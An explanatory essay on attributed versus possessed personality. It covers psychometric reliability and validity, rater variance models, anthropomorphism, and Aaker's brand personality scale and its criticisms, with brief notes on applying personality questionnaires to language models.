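# Attributed personality: what brand and robot research implies for language models

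## What it means to attribute a personality and what it means to have one

Attributed personality is the set of traits that observers ascribe to a person or thing, whether or not it has them. Psychologists have long collected such descriptions of people, marketing researchers collect them for brands, and specialists in human-robot interaction collect them for robots. More recently, researchers have applied the same kinds of questionnaires to language models, the programs that generate chatbots' replies. In each field, researchers disagree about what the scores describe. A score might reflect the thing being rated (the target), the person rating it (the rater), or an effect of asking the question at all.

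Someone might call a friend, a brand of soup, a household robot and a chatbot "sincere", but different things would make each statement true. The friend is sincere if she tends to mean what she says, even if nobody has ever noticed. Soup has no intentions, but the brand could be called sincere in the looser sense that shoppers think of it as honest and homely. This is close to the marketing scholar Jennifer Aaker's 1997 definition of brand personality as the human characteristics people associate with a brand. Calling the brand sincere could also be shorthand for saying that the manufacturer's labels are accurate. The robot's engineers may have given it a steady gaze and a level voice so that people would find it sincere. The program that produces this manner is a stable feature of the robot, but the robot is sincere only if it also has something like beliefs for its words to match. Researchers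 disagree about whether chatbots meet that condition.

A possessed personality, unlike an attributed one, consists of stable tendencies in the target that produce its behaviour and exist whether or not anyone rates them. Everyday speech uses "personality" for both. In *Socioanalytic Theory*, Hogan and Blickle (2013) separate two old meanings of the word: the distinctive impression a person makes on others, which they equate with reputation, and the processes inside the person that explain their behaviour. They think reputation is the better predictor of what someone will do because it summarises past behaviour, while the inner processes explain why they do it. *Thinking about personality*, a reply to a later statement of the theory, objects that reputation may be even more ambiguous than a self-reported trait. The soup can have a personality in the first sense without the second, since a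 brand can have a reputation without an inner life.

In people, the personality others attribute and the personality a person has often coincide. *Your Friends Know How Long You Will Live* (Jackson et al., 2015) used records on 600 people first studied between 1935 and 1938, in their mid-twenties. Friends, including some bridesmaids and groomsmen, had rated the participants' personalities, and Jackson's team matched those ratings to deaths through 2013. Men whose friends saw them as conscientious and open lived longer, as did women whose friends saw them as emotionally stable and agreeable. The friends' ratings predicted length of life better than the participants' own did. Impressions that existed only in the friends' heads could hardly have done that, so the friends were presumably perceiving something real about the participants. It is a little less certain what they perceived in the women.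 Jackson suggested that agreeable and stable women may have done well partly because they suited the role that the 1930s assigned to wives, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Friends know how long you'll live, study finds*.

### Measuring a trait

Questionnaires about personality come in two main forms. In a self-report, the target answers about itself, such as when the friend marks how well "I keep my promises" describes her. In an observer rating, someone else answers about the target. For example, a colleague marks how well "she keeps her promises" fits. Observers were the better source in the longevity study, which is evidence against pairing self-reports with possessed personality and observer ratings with attributed personality. Hogan and Blickle go further, arguing that people use self-reports to tell others how they would like to be regarded, rather than consulting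 an accurate memory of their own conduct. Unlike a soup, a chatbot can fill in a questionnaire about itself.

Each statement in a questionnaire is called an item. Most items use the Likert format, in which the rater picks a point on a graded scale, such as 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) for "this robot is sincere". Researchers then use factor analysis to group items whose scores rise and fall together into a few dimensions, or factors. If people who score high on "talkative" also tend to score high on "energetic" and "assertive", the three items form one factor. The method yields only the grouping, so the researcher chooses the name, which in this case may be extraversion. Analyses of this kind are also the main basis for the Big Five, the standard dimensions of human personality, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (the opposite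 of emotional stability).

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would recur if someone repeated the measurement. The usual estimate is Cronbach's alpha, which researchers compute from how strongly the items correlate with one another. In its standardised form, for $k$ items with an average correlation of $\bar{r}$,

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{r}}$$

Seven items such as "honest", "genuine" and "truthful", with an average correlation of .5, give an alpha of .88. Fourteen such items give .93, although the added items may measure nothing new.

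The HRI Scale Database, a reference site for questionnaires in human-robot interaction, defines construct validity partly as the extent to which a scale measures what its developers built it to measure. A sincerity scale lacks construct validity if people score high on it because they are good-looking rather than because they are sincere. Whether a scale is valid therefore depends on which attribute the researcher wants to measure. A questionnaire about the soup could be a valid measure of how sincere shoppers find the brand without measuring any sincerity in the brand itself.

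### Why consistent answers do not establish validity

Alpha depends only on the correlations among items, so it gives no information about what the items mean. In *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, Arias et al. (2020) asked 548 people how accurately seven adjectives from a random word generator, such as "cethonit" and "wirington", described them. Alpha was .89 for the invented words and .91 for seven real extraversion adjectives that the same people rated. A single-factor model fitted the invented words better than the real ones.

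Arias et al. found that the apparent trait came from three groups of respondents, whose answers resembled sticking to the midpoint, disagreeing with everything, and responding more or less at random. Mixing those habits produces correlations that look like a dimension.

People can also answer an odd question consistently by settling on a private interpretation and keeping to it. In a second experiment, which repeated earlier work by the psychologist Andrew Maul, 610 people responded to statements such as "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are", where "gavagai" is a nonsense word standing in for "intelligent". Their answers had an alpha of .92. About four fifths said afterwards that they had given the word a meaning. Alpha was .97 among those who took it to mean something like personality and .55 among those who gave it no meaning. Consumer researchers have obtained personality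 ratings even for rocks, and people asked whether a soup is sincere can settle on an interpretation in the same way, even if they have never considered the question before.

Maul concluded from his version of these experiments that any survey should be expected to produce good-looking statistics. Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017) disagreed in *How to Measure Nothing*. Researchers usually have to work hard, dropping and rewording items, before a scale produces such statistics. Maul's items produced them because they were nearly interchangeable, and people answer interchangeable questions alike whatever they take them to mean. Later data from Arias et al. support this objection, since seven meaningful statements with deliberately unrelated content showed no factor structure. A high alpha is therefore evidence that something organised the answers. For validity in the strong sense, Rhemtulla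 and colleagues also require that the attribute in the scale's name causes the differences in scores. They recommend looking beyond self-reports to behaviour.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, made that comparison for language models. He wrote 300 self-report items about things such models do, for example refusing harmless requests, and put each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five factors, each with an alpha of at least .93, so the questionnaire would have looked excellent by its internal statistics alone. Human raters then judged samples of the models' writing. Their ratings had an average correlation of .09 with the models' self-reports, which is close to zero. The human ratings correlated .51 on average with ratings from a panel of other language models, so they were not just noise.

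Alpha can also stay high while the answers hardly vary. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) reports alphas from .82 to .99 for models' ratings, compared with .82 to .97 for people's. Yet one model's composite score on a moral scale did not vary in two of the experimental conditions. According to the study, high internal consistency is not enough to show that models use a scale as people do.

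### The parts of a rating

If consistency among items cannot settle what a rating describes, it helps to ask where the differences between ratings come from. Let $Y_{ijk}$ be the score that rater $i$ gives target $j$ on occasion $k$. It has five parts:

$$Y_{ijk} = \mu + t_j + r_i + (tr)_{ij} + e_{ijk}$$

Suppose several people rate the sincerity of several chatbots from 1 to 9. The general mean, $\mu$, is the average of all the ratings, say 5. The target effect, $t_j$, is how far one chatbot's average rating lies from that mean. A chatbot that people generally find more sincere than the others might have a target effect of +1. The rater effect, $r_i$, is how far one person's average rating across chatbots lies from the mean, so a generous rater might have +0.5. The target-by-rater effect, $(tr)_{ij}$, is this person's lasting response to this chatbot beyond what the first two effects predict.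 It might be −1 if the chatbot's cheerfulness puts her off. Error, $e_{ijk}$, is whatever would not recur if she rated the same chatbot again, such as +0.5 because she was in a good mood. Her rating is then 5 + 1 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 6.

This equation is closely related to the Social Relations Model, which psychologists apply to groups whose members all rate one another. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a social relations structural equation model* presents a version with a mean, a perceiver effect, a target effect and a relationship effect, such as one person's unique liking for another. The relationship effect in this version includes error, and separating the two requires each rater to rate each target more than once. If the effects are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of the ratings, so each effect accounts for a share of the total. The target variance is the share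 due to differences between targets.

The shares of variance due to the perceiver, the target and their pairing differ greatly between judgements. *Explaining the longitudinal interplay of personality and social relationships* found that in laboratory groups, the particular pairing of two people accounted for 49% of the variance in liking. The perceiver accounted for 52% of the variance in people's beliefs about how much others like them. The target accounted for 27% of the variance in both attractiveness and assertiveness, which are easy to see, and this was considered relatively large for target variance.

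A target effect shows that something about the target moves the ratings, not that the target has the trait being rated. The clearest example is *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* (Lavan and Sutherland, 2024), in which listeners heard the first two words of a German greeting, "Guten Morgen", in 84 voices and rated every voice twice. Listeners partly agreed about which speakers sounded trustworthy, and the target effect was about as large as the target-by-rater effect. But nobody can accurately judge trustworthiness from the sound of a voice. The agreement came from something in the recordings, perhaps pitch, and from shared ideas about how a trustworthy person sounds. Listeners agreed much more about gender. A voice is good evidence of gender, so the attributed gender usually matches the actual one, although the equation has the same form as it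 does for trustworthiness.

People can also differ in a trait without raters agreeing on who has more of it. *Narcissism in Action*, a study of teams in escape rooms, found reliable target effects for "confident" and "supportive" but none for "competent" or "trustworthy". The team members probably differed in trustworthiness but had few chances to show it in an hour or so of puzzles.

Target variance also depends on which targets the researcher picks. When Lavan and Sutherland used a second set of recordings with a narrower range of ages, the target effect for perceived age shrank. Likewise, a researcher who compared ten very similar chatbots could find little target variance, even if a more varied set would show a good deal.

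Averaging over raters makes target effects easier to detect, because rater quirks and error tend to cancel. Jackson gave this as one reason why friends' ratings beat self-reports, since several friends can rate a person but a self-report comes from only one rater. Averaging can also mislead, and *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* criticises the habit of computing alpha across raters, finding it high, and then analysing only the averages. Suppose target variance is 20% of the total, the rater effect is another 20%, and the remaining 60% is target-by-rater effect and error. With 30 raters, alpha for the average rating is .91, even though four fifths of the variation in individual ratings does not come from general differences between targets.

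### Anthropomorphism

Research on anthropomorphism may help explain why people are willing to rate a soup or a chatbot for sincerity. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) describes anthropomorphism as the tendency to give nonhuman agents humanlike characteristics, motives, intentions or emotions, and proposes three conditions to explain why people do this much more at some times than at others. People anthropomorphise more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to apply, as it might with a robot that has eyes; when they want to understand or predict what the thing will do, as with a laptop that freezes for no visible reason; and when they lack social connection to other people. *Social Cognition Unbound* (Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo, 2010) concludes that these factors appear to account for a significant amount of the variation in how much people anthropomorphise.

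The conditions can affect different parts of a rating. Eyes are a feature of the robot, so they can produce a target effect. Most raters may find a robot with eyes friendlier than a box on wheels, even if neither machine is friendly. A lonely rater might score every chatbot as warmer, which would be a rater effect, or only the one she talks to each evening, which would be a target-by-rater effect.

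Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, complain that robot researchers often confuse what designers build into a machine, which they call "humanlikeness", with what observers make of it, which they call "anthropomorphism". In one of their examples, a robot with humanlike eyes moves away when a person approaches. Observers who see the same movement may attribute very different traits to the robot. One may conclude that it is frightened, another that it is politely giving way.

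People need very little prompting to attribute a personality. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) describe an animation by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which viewers saw pursuit, fear and escape in the movements of triangles and circles. They also describe the ELIZA effect, named after Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, in which users credit a program with more understanding or empathy than its mechanism justifies. Some current research on language models therefore limits its claims. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) has one model rate the Big Five traits expressed in another's dialogue, and presents the scores as estimates of perceived traits, not of the model's "true" personality.

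An attribution can be true even if anthropomorphism produced it. People judge chatbots in much the same way as they judge one another, and the friends who filled in questionnaires in the 1930s judged well that way. Freire and colleagues accept that some psychological descriptions of artificial systems may be warranted, but they want each capacity to be justified separately, with evidence about how the system works as well as how it talks.

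## The view that attributed personality is real and measurable: the brand personality scale

Many marketing researchers hold that a brand's personality is just the set of human characteristics that consumers associate with it, which is how Aaker's *Dimensions of Brand Personality* (1997) defines it. On this definition, a brand's personality is a fact about consumers, much as a word's meaning is a fact about the people who use it. A single shopper can still be wrong about how the public sees Campbell's soup, and a researcher can learn the public's view by asking enough people.

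Aaker gives the example of two vodkas: people asked to imagine Absolut as a person tend to describe a cool, contemporary 25-year-old, while Stoli comes across as an intellectual, conservative older man. She argues that such associations tend to last and to set a brand apart from its competitors. They also let people choose a brand to show what kind of person they are or would like to be, a reason that has little to do with the product's practical features.

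The standard of accuracy for brand personality differs from the one for people. The friends in the longevity study could have been wrong about the participants, and the death records were evidence that they were not. Consumers in general can't be wrong in this way about whether Campbell's is wholesome, because the brand's wholesomeness consists of their seeing it that way. A scale can still fail, however, if consumers formed such associations only when they answered the questionnaire, as some critics argue.

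Kumar (2018), in *Story of Aaker's brand personality scale criticism*, dates the concept of brand personality to 1955, before Aaker's scale existed, and credits her with reviving a sluggish field. More than 8,900 papers had cited her scale by 2018, according to *Brand Personality Scale* (Dikcius, Seimiene and Casas, 2018).

### Where a brand's traits come from

People infer a person's character from behaviour, appearance, attitudes and demographic characteristics such as age. According to Aaker, consumers can form an impression of a brand's personality from any contact with it. They transfer traits directly to the brand from its typical users, the company's staff and chief executive, and the celebrities who endorse it. They also infer traits indirectly from things such as the brand's name, logo, price, advertising style and the shops that sell it. Aaker counts gender, age and class as part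 of a brand's personality. When she was writing, Saks Fifth Avenue seemed upper class and Kmart blue collar because of their prices, and Apple seemed younger than IBM partly because it had entered the market later.

Kumar reports that after advertisements in India repeatedly paired the cola Thums-Up with the actor Salman Khan, consumers came to see the drink as youthful and adventurous, like Khan's public image. Indian consumers do not see motorcycle brands as sincere or sentimental, which Kumar explains by saying that marketers have never presented them that way. If he is right, the ratings reflect advertising that came before the questionnaire. In terms of the five-part equation, advertising can produce a target effect without giving the motorcycle any inner tendencies.

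*Advancing Antecedents of Brand Personality* (Wang, Heinberg and Eisend, 2025) tested these sources of personality by pooling 1,441 results from 95 papers published between 1997 and 2024. After correction for unreliable measurement, the personality that consumers perceived had an average correlation of .41 with companies' branding activities and .17 with product design. Both results support Aaker's account. But the highest correlation, .46, was with the consumer's own personality. An outgoing person may choose brands that she finds exciting, project her own liveliness onto them, or give high ratings to both herself and the brands. The correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but it was higher for products that people use to express who they are, which fits the first two a little better than the third.

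### How Aaker built the scale

Before 1997, marketers who wanted to measure brand personality either made up a list of traits for the occasion or borrowed a questionnaire about people. Aaker wanted a scale that would work for brands of any product. She first collected 204 candidate traits from questionnaires about the Big Five and related models, 133 from marketers' existing scales, and 295 from 16 people who wrote down the traits that familiar brands brought to mind. After she removed duplicates, 309 remained. Another 25 people then rated how well each trait described brands in general, on a scale from 1 to 7. Aaker kept the 114 traits that reached a rating of 6, so this small panel strongly influenced what the finished scale could measure.

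She chose the brands from a commercial survey of 131 well-known names. A clustering procedure had sorted these into nine groups of brands with similar personality profiles. She took four brands from each group and added Levi's jeans, for a total of 37. She wanted both products that people buy for practical reasons and products that they buy to express themselves, so the list ranged from Campbell's soup, Michelin tires and Advil painkillers to Porsche, MTV and Hallmark cards.

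Aaker sent out 1,200 questionnaires, and 631 people returned them. The sample resembled the US population in gender, age, income, ethnicity and region. Each person rated ten brands, one of which was always Levi's. At the start of the questionnaire, Aaker asked people to "think of each brand as if it were a person". She acknowledged that this might sound unusual and gave examples: Pepto Bismol, a stomach medicine, might be kind and caring, and Dr Pepper might be non-conforming and fun. Each person then made 1,140 ratings, scoring how well each of the 114 traits described each brand from 1 (not at all descriptive) to 5 (extremely descriptive).

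To find the dimensions, Aaker used principal components analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, with a rotation that keeps the dimensions uncorrelated. She settled on five because the statistics dropped noticeably after the fifth, the sixth and seventh contained only three traits each, and she found the first five the easiest to interpret. Together, the five explained 92% of the variance. The same five dimensions appeared when she analysed men, women, younger people and older people separately, with similarity coefficients between .92 and .95, where 1 would mean an identical pattern.

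To shorten the list, Aaker analysed the traits within each dimension and found 15 narrower groups, which she called facets. The "wholesome" facet of sincerity, for example, includes "original" as well as "wholesome". She chose three traits to represent each facet, which gave 45. Two months after the first questionnaire, 81 of the original raters filled it in again, and she dropped three traits whose scores correlated below .60 with the earlier ones. The remaining 42 form the Brand Personality Scale.

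| Dimension | Typical brand | Some of its traits | Number of traits | Variance explained | Alpha | Correlation after two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | Hallmark cards | honest, wholesome, cheerful | 11 | 26.5% | .93 | .75 |
| Excitement | MTV | daring, cool, up-to-date | 11 | 25.1% | .95 | .74 |
| Competence | *The Wall Street Journal* | reliable, intelligent, successful | 9 | 17.5% | .93 | .76 |
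| Sophistication | Guess jeans | upper class, glamorous, charming | 6 | 11.9% | .91 | .75 |
| Ruggedness | Nike tennis shoes | outdoorsy, masculine, tough | 5 | 8.8% | .90 | .77 |

The separate shares of variance add up to about 90%, while Aaker reports 92% for the five dimensions together. The alphas are high, but Arias and colleagues showed that invented adjectives can reach similar values. The correlations after two months are better evidence, because someone answering at random would not reproduce her earlier answers. They do not by themselves show that consumers agree with one another, since one consumer's dislike of Kmart can also last two months.

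Aaker then tested the five dimensions by having another 180 people rate 20 brands in ten product categories that the first study had not used, including Marlboro cigarettes, Bic razors and Marriott hotels. She picked these brands because they were well known, without regard to their personalities. She used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well a structure specified in advance reproduces the data. On one common index of fit, where 1 is the best possible value, the five dimensions scored .98 if she allowed them to correlate and .94 if she did not. The typical gap between observed and predicted values was .07 with correlation and .15 without it. So the dimensions held up on new brands, but they are probably correlated. This may be because brands that score high on one dimension tend to score high on others, or because raters who give high marks on one tend to give them on others.

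### Comparison with the Big Five

Three of the dimensions resemble dimensions of human personality. Aaker matches sincerity with agreeableness, because both involve warmth and acceptance, excitement with extraversion (sociability, energy and activity), and competence with conscientiousness (responsibility and dependability). Sophistication and ruggedness have no counterpart. Aaker suggests that the first three draw on an innate part of human personality, whereas these two concern qualities that people want but do not necessarily have. Advertisements for Mercedes and Revlon present a glamorous life to aspire to, and those for Marlboro and Harley-Davidson glamorise an American ideal of strength and masculinity.

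The resemblance to the Big Five is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the candidate traits came from Big Five questionnaires. As Kumar observes, some similarity was bound to result. The absence of a dimension like neuroticism is also hard to interpret. Aaker used mainly positive traits, on the grounds that people usually have positive associations with brands and that the scale was meant to help explain why they approach products. A list with few words like "anxious" and "moody" could hardly have produced such a dimension, even if consumers do find some brands anxious.

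### What averaging over raters does

Before looking for dimensions, Aaker averaged the ratings over raters, so that Campbell's soup, for example, had one score for "honest", one for "daring" and so on. She then correlated the 114 traits across the 37 brands. She averaged because she wanted to find the dimensions that consumers in general perceive, rather than how individuals differ in their response to a particular brand. But averaging changes the numbers a great deal.

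An example with invented figures shows how much. Suppose that ratings of honesty have a target variance of 0.2, and that the rater effects, target-by-rater effects and error together have a variance of 1.5. Differences between brands then make up 0.2 / 1.7, or about 12%, of the variance in single ratings. If $n$ different people rate each brand independently, averaging leaves the target variance $\sigma^2_t$ as it was and divides the other variance $\sigma^2_o$ by $n$. The share of target variance in the averages is therefore

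$$\frac{\sigma^2_t}{\sigma^2_t + \sigma^2_o / n}$$

With ten raters, the share of target variance is 57%. In Aaker's first study, about 158 of the 631 participants rated each brand other than Levi's. With 158 raters, the other variance shrinks to 1.5 / 158, or about 0.0095, and the share of target variance rises to 0.2 / 0.2095, or about 95%. The share rises because more ratings are averaged, while two people picked at random agree no more than before.

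Averaging also strengthens the correlations between traits, on which the dimensions depend. Suppose that cheerfulness has the same variances as honesty, that the two target effects correlate at .9, and that the ratings otherwise have nothing in common. Single ratings of the two traits would correlate at only about .11, but averages over 158 people would correlate at about .86. An analysis would almost certainly put the traits in the same dimension if it used the averages, but might not if it used single ratings.

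The total variance of 1.7 in this example is realistic, but the way it divides is invented. An appendix to Aaker's article gives each trait's standard deviation across 9,910 ratings, the number that 631 people rating ten brands and 180 people rating twenty would produce. The standard deviations range from 1.26 to 1.45, so the variances range from about 1.6 to 2.1. Ratings spread evenly across the five points of the scale would have a standard deviation of 1.41. Aaker does not report how much of the spread came from differences between brands.

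Aaker's figure of 92% therefore describes average brand profiles. Five dimensions capture nearly all the differences among the average profiles of 37 brands, which is useful for comparing the public images of Pepsi and Coca-Cola but doesn't show how much of one person's view of Pepsi they capture. The same limit applies to her check with Levi's jeans, which all four groups of raters had judged. The groups' average ratings did not differ significantly, which she took as a sign of high agreement about the brand, but averages from groups of about 158 people will usually be close even if the individuals disagree widely.

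Averaging consumers' ratings is reasonable when researchers want to compare brands. If a brand's personality is what consumers share, then one rater's quirks are noise, and averaging removes them. Gorbaniuk and Wilczewski (2017) distinguish studies of brand personality that analyse averaged profiles, which they call ecological data, from studies that analyse individual or mixed data, and caution that these can reveal different things. Traits that go together across brands need not go together in one person's judgements. The public might generally find rugged brands unglamorous, yet someone who loves her Levi's could consider them both rugged and glamorous. A researcher who wants to know whether she will buy another pair needs dimensions that describe individual perceptions.

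### More traits than brands

Aaker estimated the correlation between every pair of 114 traits, 6,441 pairs in all, from the same 37 brands. Each correlation was therefore based on only 37 brand averages per trait, regardless of how many people rated the brands. If the brands were a random sample, an observed correlation of .60 would have a 95% confidence interval from about .34 to .77. Narrowing that interval much would require more brands, because another thousand raters would only make each brand's average more precise.

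The averages of 37 brands can differ in at most 36 independent ways, so 36 components would explain all the variance whatever the ratings were. Even if the 114 traits were unrelated, the first five components would explain about a quarter of the variance by chance. Aaker's five dimensions explain 92%, far more than the number of brands and traits alone would produce. However, one of her criteria for keeping a dimension was easy to meet. She required an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that the dimension had to explain more variance than a single trait does, but with 114 traits and at most 36 components, the average eigenvalue is above 3.

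The main risk is that the dimensions depend on which brands were in the study. A list with no jeans, athletic shoes or cars might not have produced ruggedness. Kumar reports a related suspicion, that ruggedness emerged because every group of raters judged Levi's. That explanation is unconvincing for the main analysis, because after averaging, Levi's counted as just one of 37 brands. The same worry applies to Contreras's questionnaire for language models, which also has far more items than targets.

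Aaker's second study is some reassurance, since the dimensions reappeared with 20 other brands. It probably also tested them on individual ratings. Her confirmatory analysis used generalised least squares, which has to invert the table of covariances between traits. If she had averaged the ratings for each brand, that table would have no inverse, because there were only 20 brands for 42 traits. She therefore presumably analysed the 3,600 separate ratings of each trait. If so, the traits group together in individual answers as well as in averages. But the separate ratings combine differences between brands with differences between people, and a rater who gives everything high marks makes all the traits correlate. This may partly explain why the model fitted better when Aaker allowed the dimensions to overlap.

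### What brand personality predicts

If these associations are real, they should affect how people treat brands, and proponents cite evidence of this as well as factor analysis. *Brand personality* (Eisend and Stokburger-Sauer, 2013) pooled 76 independent samples from 56 studies that used Aaker's dimensions, and related brand personality to "brand success variables", including attitudes towards the brand, commitment to it and intentions to buy. Sincerity and competence had the strongest influence on these variables, while excitement and ruggedness had the weakest influence on attitude and commitment. These differences are a point in favour of having several dimensions, because there would be no obvious reason for them if the scale measured only general approval.

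The effects were also stronger for mature brands than for young ones. This is roughly consistent with the view, since consumers have had longer to form associations with a mature brand and more chances to learn them from advertising and each other.

More recent work has focused on intentions to buy. Chen and Cai (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of Brand Personality's Influence on Purchase Intentions*, combined 33 studies with 13,227 participants and found an average correlation of .59 (95% confidence interval .51 to .68) between brand personality and intention to buy, which is large for research of this kind. In their statistical model, perceived value accounted for about 37% of the effect. People who saw more personality in a brand also thought it better value, and people who thought it better value were more inclined to buy it.

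Correlations like this one may be inflated, because when the same person rates a brand's personality and then reports whether she would buy it, liking the brand can raise both answers. Most of the traits are compliments, so a shopper who loves a chocolate bar may rate it "honest" and "cheerful" for that reason alone. People also don't always buy what they say they will.

Experiments can partly address this problem because the researcher decides who learns about the brand's personality. *An empirical analysis of the brand personality effect* describes an experiment with 192 participants. Participants exposed to a brand's personality judged the product more favourably and had more associations with the brand, including more that were unique to it. This supports the claim that a brand's personality can change how consumers respond, rather than merely reflect what they already felt.

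Consumers' ratings of brands predict what the consumers themselves think and intend to do, unlike the friends' ratings in the longevity study. This is good evidence that attributed personality exists and has effects. But we would expect the same result if the personality existed only in consumers' minds, so it isn't evidence that the soup company itself is honest.

### A narrower definition

Aaker's definition covers any human characteristic, and her 42 traits include "feminine", "good looking", "upper class", "Western" and "corporate". Psychologists would not usually count sex, looks or social class as part of personality. In 2003 the marketing researchers Azoulay and Kapferer proposed a stricter definition, quoted by Kumar, which limits brand personality to the human personality traits that are both applicable to brands and relevant for them. They accepted that brands have personalities,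 and objected only to using the word "personality" for everything human that people associate with a brand.

Geuens, Weijters and de Wulf (2009), in *A new measure of brand personality*, followed the stricter approach and built a scale containing only personality items. They studied 193 brands with 12,789 Belgian respondents and found five dimensions, which *Responsible brands vs active brands* lists as responsibility, activity, aggressiveness, simplicity and emotionality. They consider these close to the Big Five. Responsibility, for instance, is similar in meaning to conscientiousness. Aaker's mostly flattering list was unlikely to produce a dimension like aggressiveness.

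The new scale also addresses the two statistical problems. It draws on more than five times as many brands as Aaker's first study, so its dimensions should depend less on which brands the researchers chose. Geuens and colleagues report that it is reliable for comparing respondents, brands within a product category, and brands across categories. A scale that works for comparing respondents can describe how one person's view of Pepsi differs from another's, which an analysis of averages cannot do. In the working-paper version, Geuens, Weijters and De Wulf (2008) add that scores were stable on retesting and that the scale was valid in nine other European countries and the United States.

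Aaker's own dimensions have replicated less well in other countries. She warned in 1997 that they might not suit other cultures, and in *Consumption Symbols as Carriers of Culture*, Aaker, Benet-Martínez and Garolera (2001) found important differences between consumers in Japan, Spain and North America. Ruggedness did not appear in Japan or Spain, while peacefulness appeared in both and passion appeared in Spain. In Lithuania, Dikcius and colleagues first had experts review the traits and remove 16 of them, including "Western" and "small-town", but Aaker's structure still fitted the answers of 604 people poorly. The researchers ended up with 13 traits in three dimensions: sincerity, modernity-excitement and competence. *Clarifying the Brand Personality Construct in Malaysia* reviews studies that found between three and eight dimensions, although it describes Aaker's scale as reliable and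 valid within the United States.

These results are fairly easy to reconcile with the view that brand personality is shared association. Spaniards and Americans see different advertisements and admire different things, so they probably associate different characteristics with the same brand. But the results limit how the scale can be used. If ruggedness is a dimension in one country but not in another, a company cannot use it to compare how rugged its jeans seem in the two places.

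Sincerity and competence turn up more widely than the other dimensions. Davies and colleagues offer an explanation in their 2018 paper, *Brand personality: theory and dimensionality*. They argue that researchers should base models of brand personality on theories of how people perceive others, rather than on human personality. When they reanalysed existing ratings with a method that allows dimensions to correlate, sincerity, competence and status could emerge. Warmth and ability are among the first things people want to know about a stranger, since they indicate whether the stranger means well and can act on it. On this account, the structure of brand ratings comes from how people judge, and it would be much the same whatever they were judging.

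## The view that the scale creates the personality it reports

If people judge everything in much the same way, they might be able to rate the personality of almost anything. Some critics of Aaker's scale therefore suspect that the ratings come more from the questionnaire than from the brands. A shopper may never have wondered whether Campbell's soup is confident, but she can still pick a number from 1 to 5 when a researcher asks. The average of many such ratings would give the soup a personality that nobody had attributed to it before the survey. Aaker assumed the opposite, writing that consumers "often imbue brands with human personality traits".

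Other critics accept that brands can have personalities in Aaker's sense, but object to her list of words, to the use of her dimensions for single brands, or to ratings that describe a type of product more than a brand. A researcher can accept any of these objections without the others, and fixing one problem sometimes makes another worse.

### Which words belong on the list

*The brand personality of rocks* (Avis, Forbes and Ferguson, 2013) quotes Azoulay and Kapferer's complaint that Aaker's traits are "an all encompassing potpourri". The list mixes words for class, sex and looks with words for temperament. A company whose jeans score high on sophistication can't tell from the score whether consumers find them charming or expensive.

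Davies and colleagues reply that Azoulay and Kapferer's criticism would be more convincing if words that don't describe temperament dominated one of the dimensions, which they say never happens. They are right about sincerity, where most of the 11 words could describe someone's temperament. But at least three of the six words for sophistication (upper class, good looking, glamorous, charming, feminine and smooth) concern class, looks or sex, and "glamorous" is arguably a fourth, so the criticism has some merit for that dimension.

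Researchers can meet the objection by choosing other words, as Geuens and colleagues did. Huang, Mitchell and Rosenbaum-Elliott (2012), in *Are consumer and brand personalities the same?*, went further and concluded that a shortened Big Five questionnaire can be applied to both brands and consumers. Avis and colleagues find this implausible. Psychologists who want a person's Big Five traits rated by someone else look for a rater who knows the person very well, such as a spouse, and few shoppers know a brand that well. Even a list of only personality words can produce opinions that consumers did not hold before.

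A stricter definition can also turn personality from something people attribute to a brand into something the brand has. Conejo, in *What is brand personality?*, proposes defining it as traits that "lead brands to regard their environment in characteristic ways" and then to communicate and behave consistently. Only the people who run a brand can regard anything, so the definition makes sense only as a description of a company's staff and habits. Consumers' ratings would be indirect evidence about those.

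### One brand at a time

Austin, Siguaw and Mattila (2003), in *A Re-Examination of the Generalizability of the Aaker Brand Personality Measurement Framework*, encourage researchers to use Aaker's dimensions when pooling data from diverse product categories, but advise "extreme caution" when measuring a single brand or pooling brands from only one category. According to Kumar, all five dimensions fitted poorly when Austin and colleagues tested the scale on restaurants. *Psychometric Properties of The Brand Personality Scale* (2007) reports similar problems in a survey of 262 MBA students at a large American business school. The expected dimensions did not appear cleanly, the evidence did not show that they were distinct from one another, and the measure of ruggedness was unreliable.

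The five-part equation suggests why this happens. When everyone rates the same brand, the target effect is the same in every rating, so it cannot make any two traits correlate. All the correlations must come from differences between raters. Across many brands, "outdoorsy" and "tough" correlate partly because advertisements for brands like Marlboro show both. Students rating a business school have no such reason to connect the two words, so one may rate it high on toughness because the exams are hard but low on outdoorsiness because it is in a city.

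Kumar defends Aaker by pointing out that a scale for all brands has to start from a wide range of brands, since results from a single brand would generalise even less. This is a fair defence of how Aaker built the scale, but it gives less support to researchers who later applied the scale unchanged to one kind of target. Kumar lists studies that did this, including ones on Formula 1 teams and a university in Thailand.

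The dimensions may also overlap. Eisend and Stokburger-Sauer (2013), in *Measurement Characteristics of Aaker's Brand Personality Dimensions*, pooled earlier studies and found that the five dimensions correlate with one another and share one general factor. Their reliability also depended on method. For example, longer dimensions such as sincerity were more reliable when studies measured facets instead of single traits. Eisend and Stokburger-Sauer note that the Big Five also share a general factor, and that each brand dimension still has its own effect on attitudes to the brand. But the general factor could be liking for the brand. If so, a brand that scores 4 on everything may just be well liked, while one that scores 4 on competence and 2 on sincerity probably has a more specific image.

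### The brand or the product

Avis (2012), in *Brand personality factor based models*, argues that words change their meaning with the thing they describe. "Smooth" means different things in ratings of a whisky and a salesman. Kumar gives the example of "rough", which might make sense for a motorcycle aimed at adventurous riders but hardly for a baby lotion. Avis also argues that ratings do not separate brands from product categories, and that researchers have no clear rule for choosing the words.

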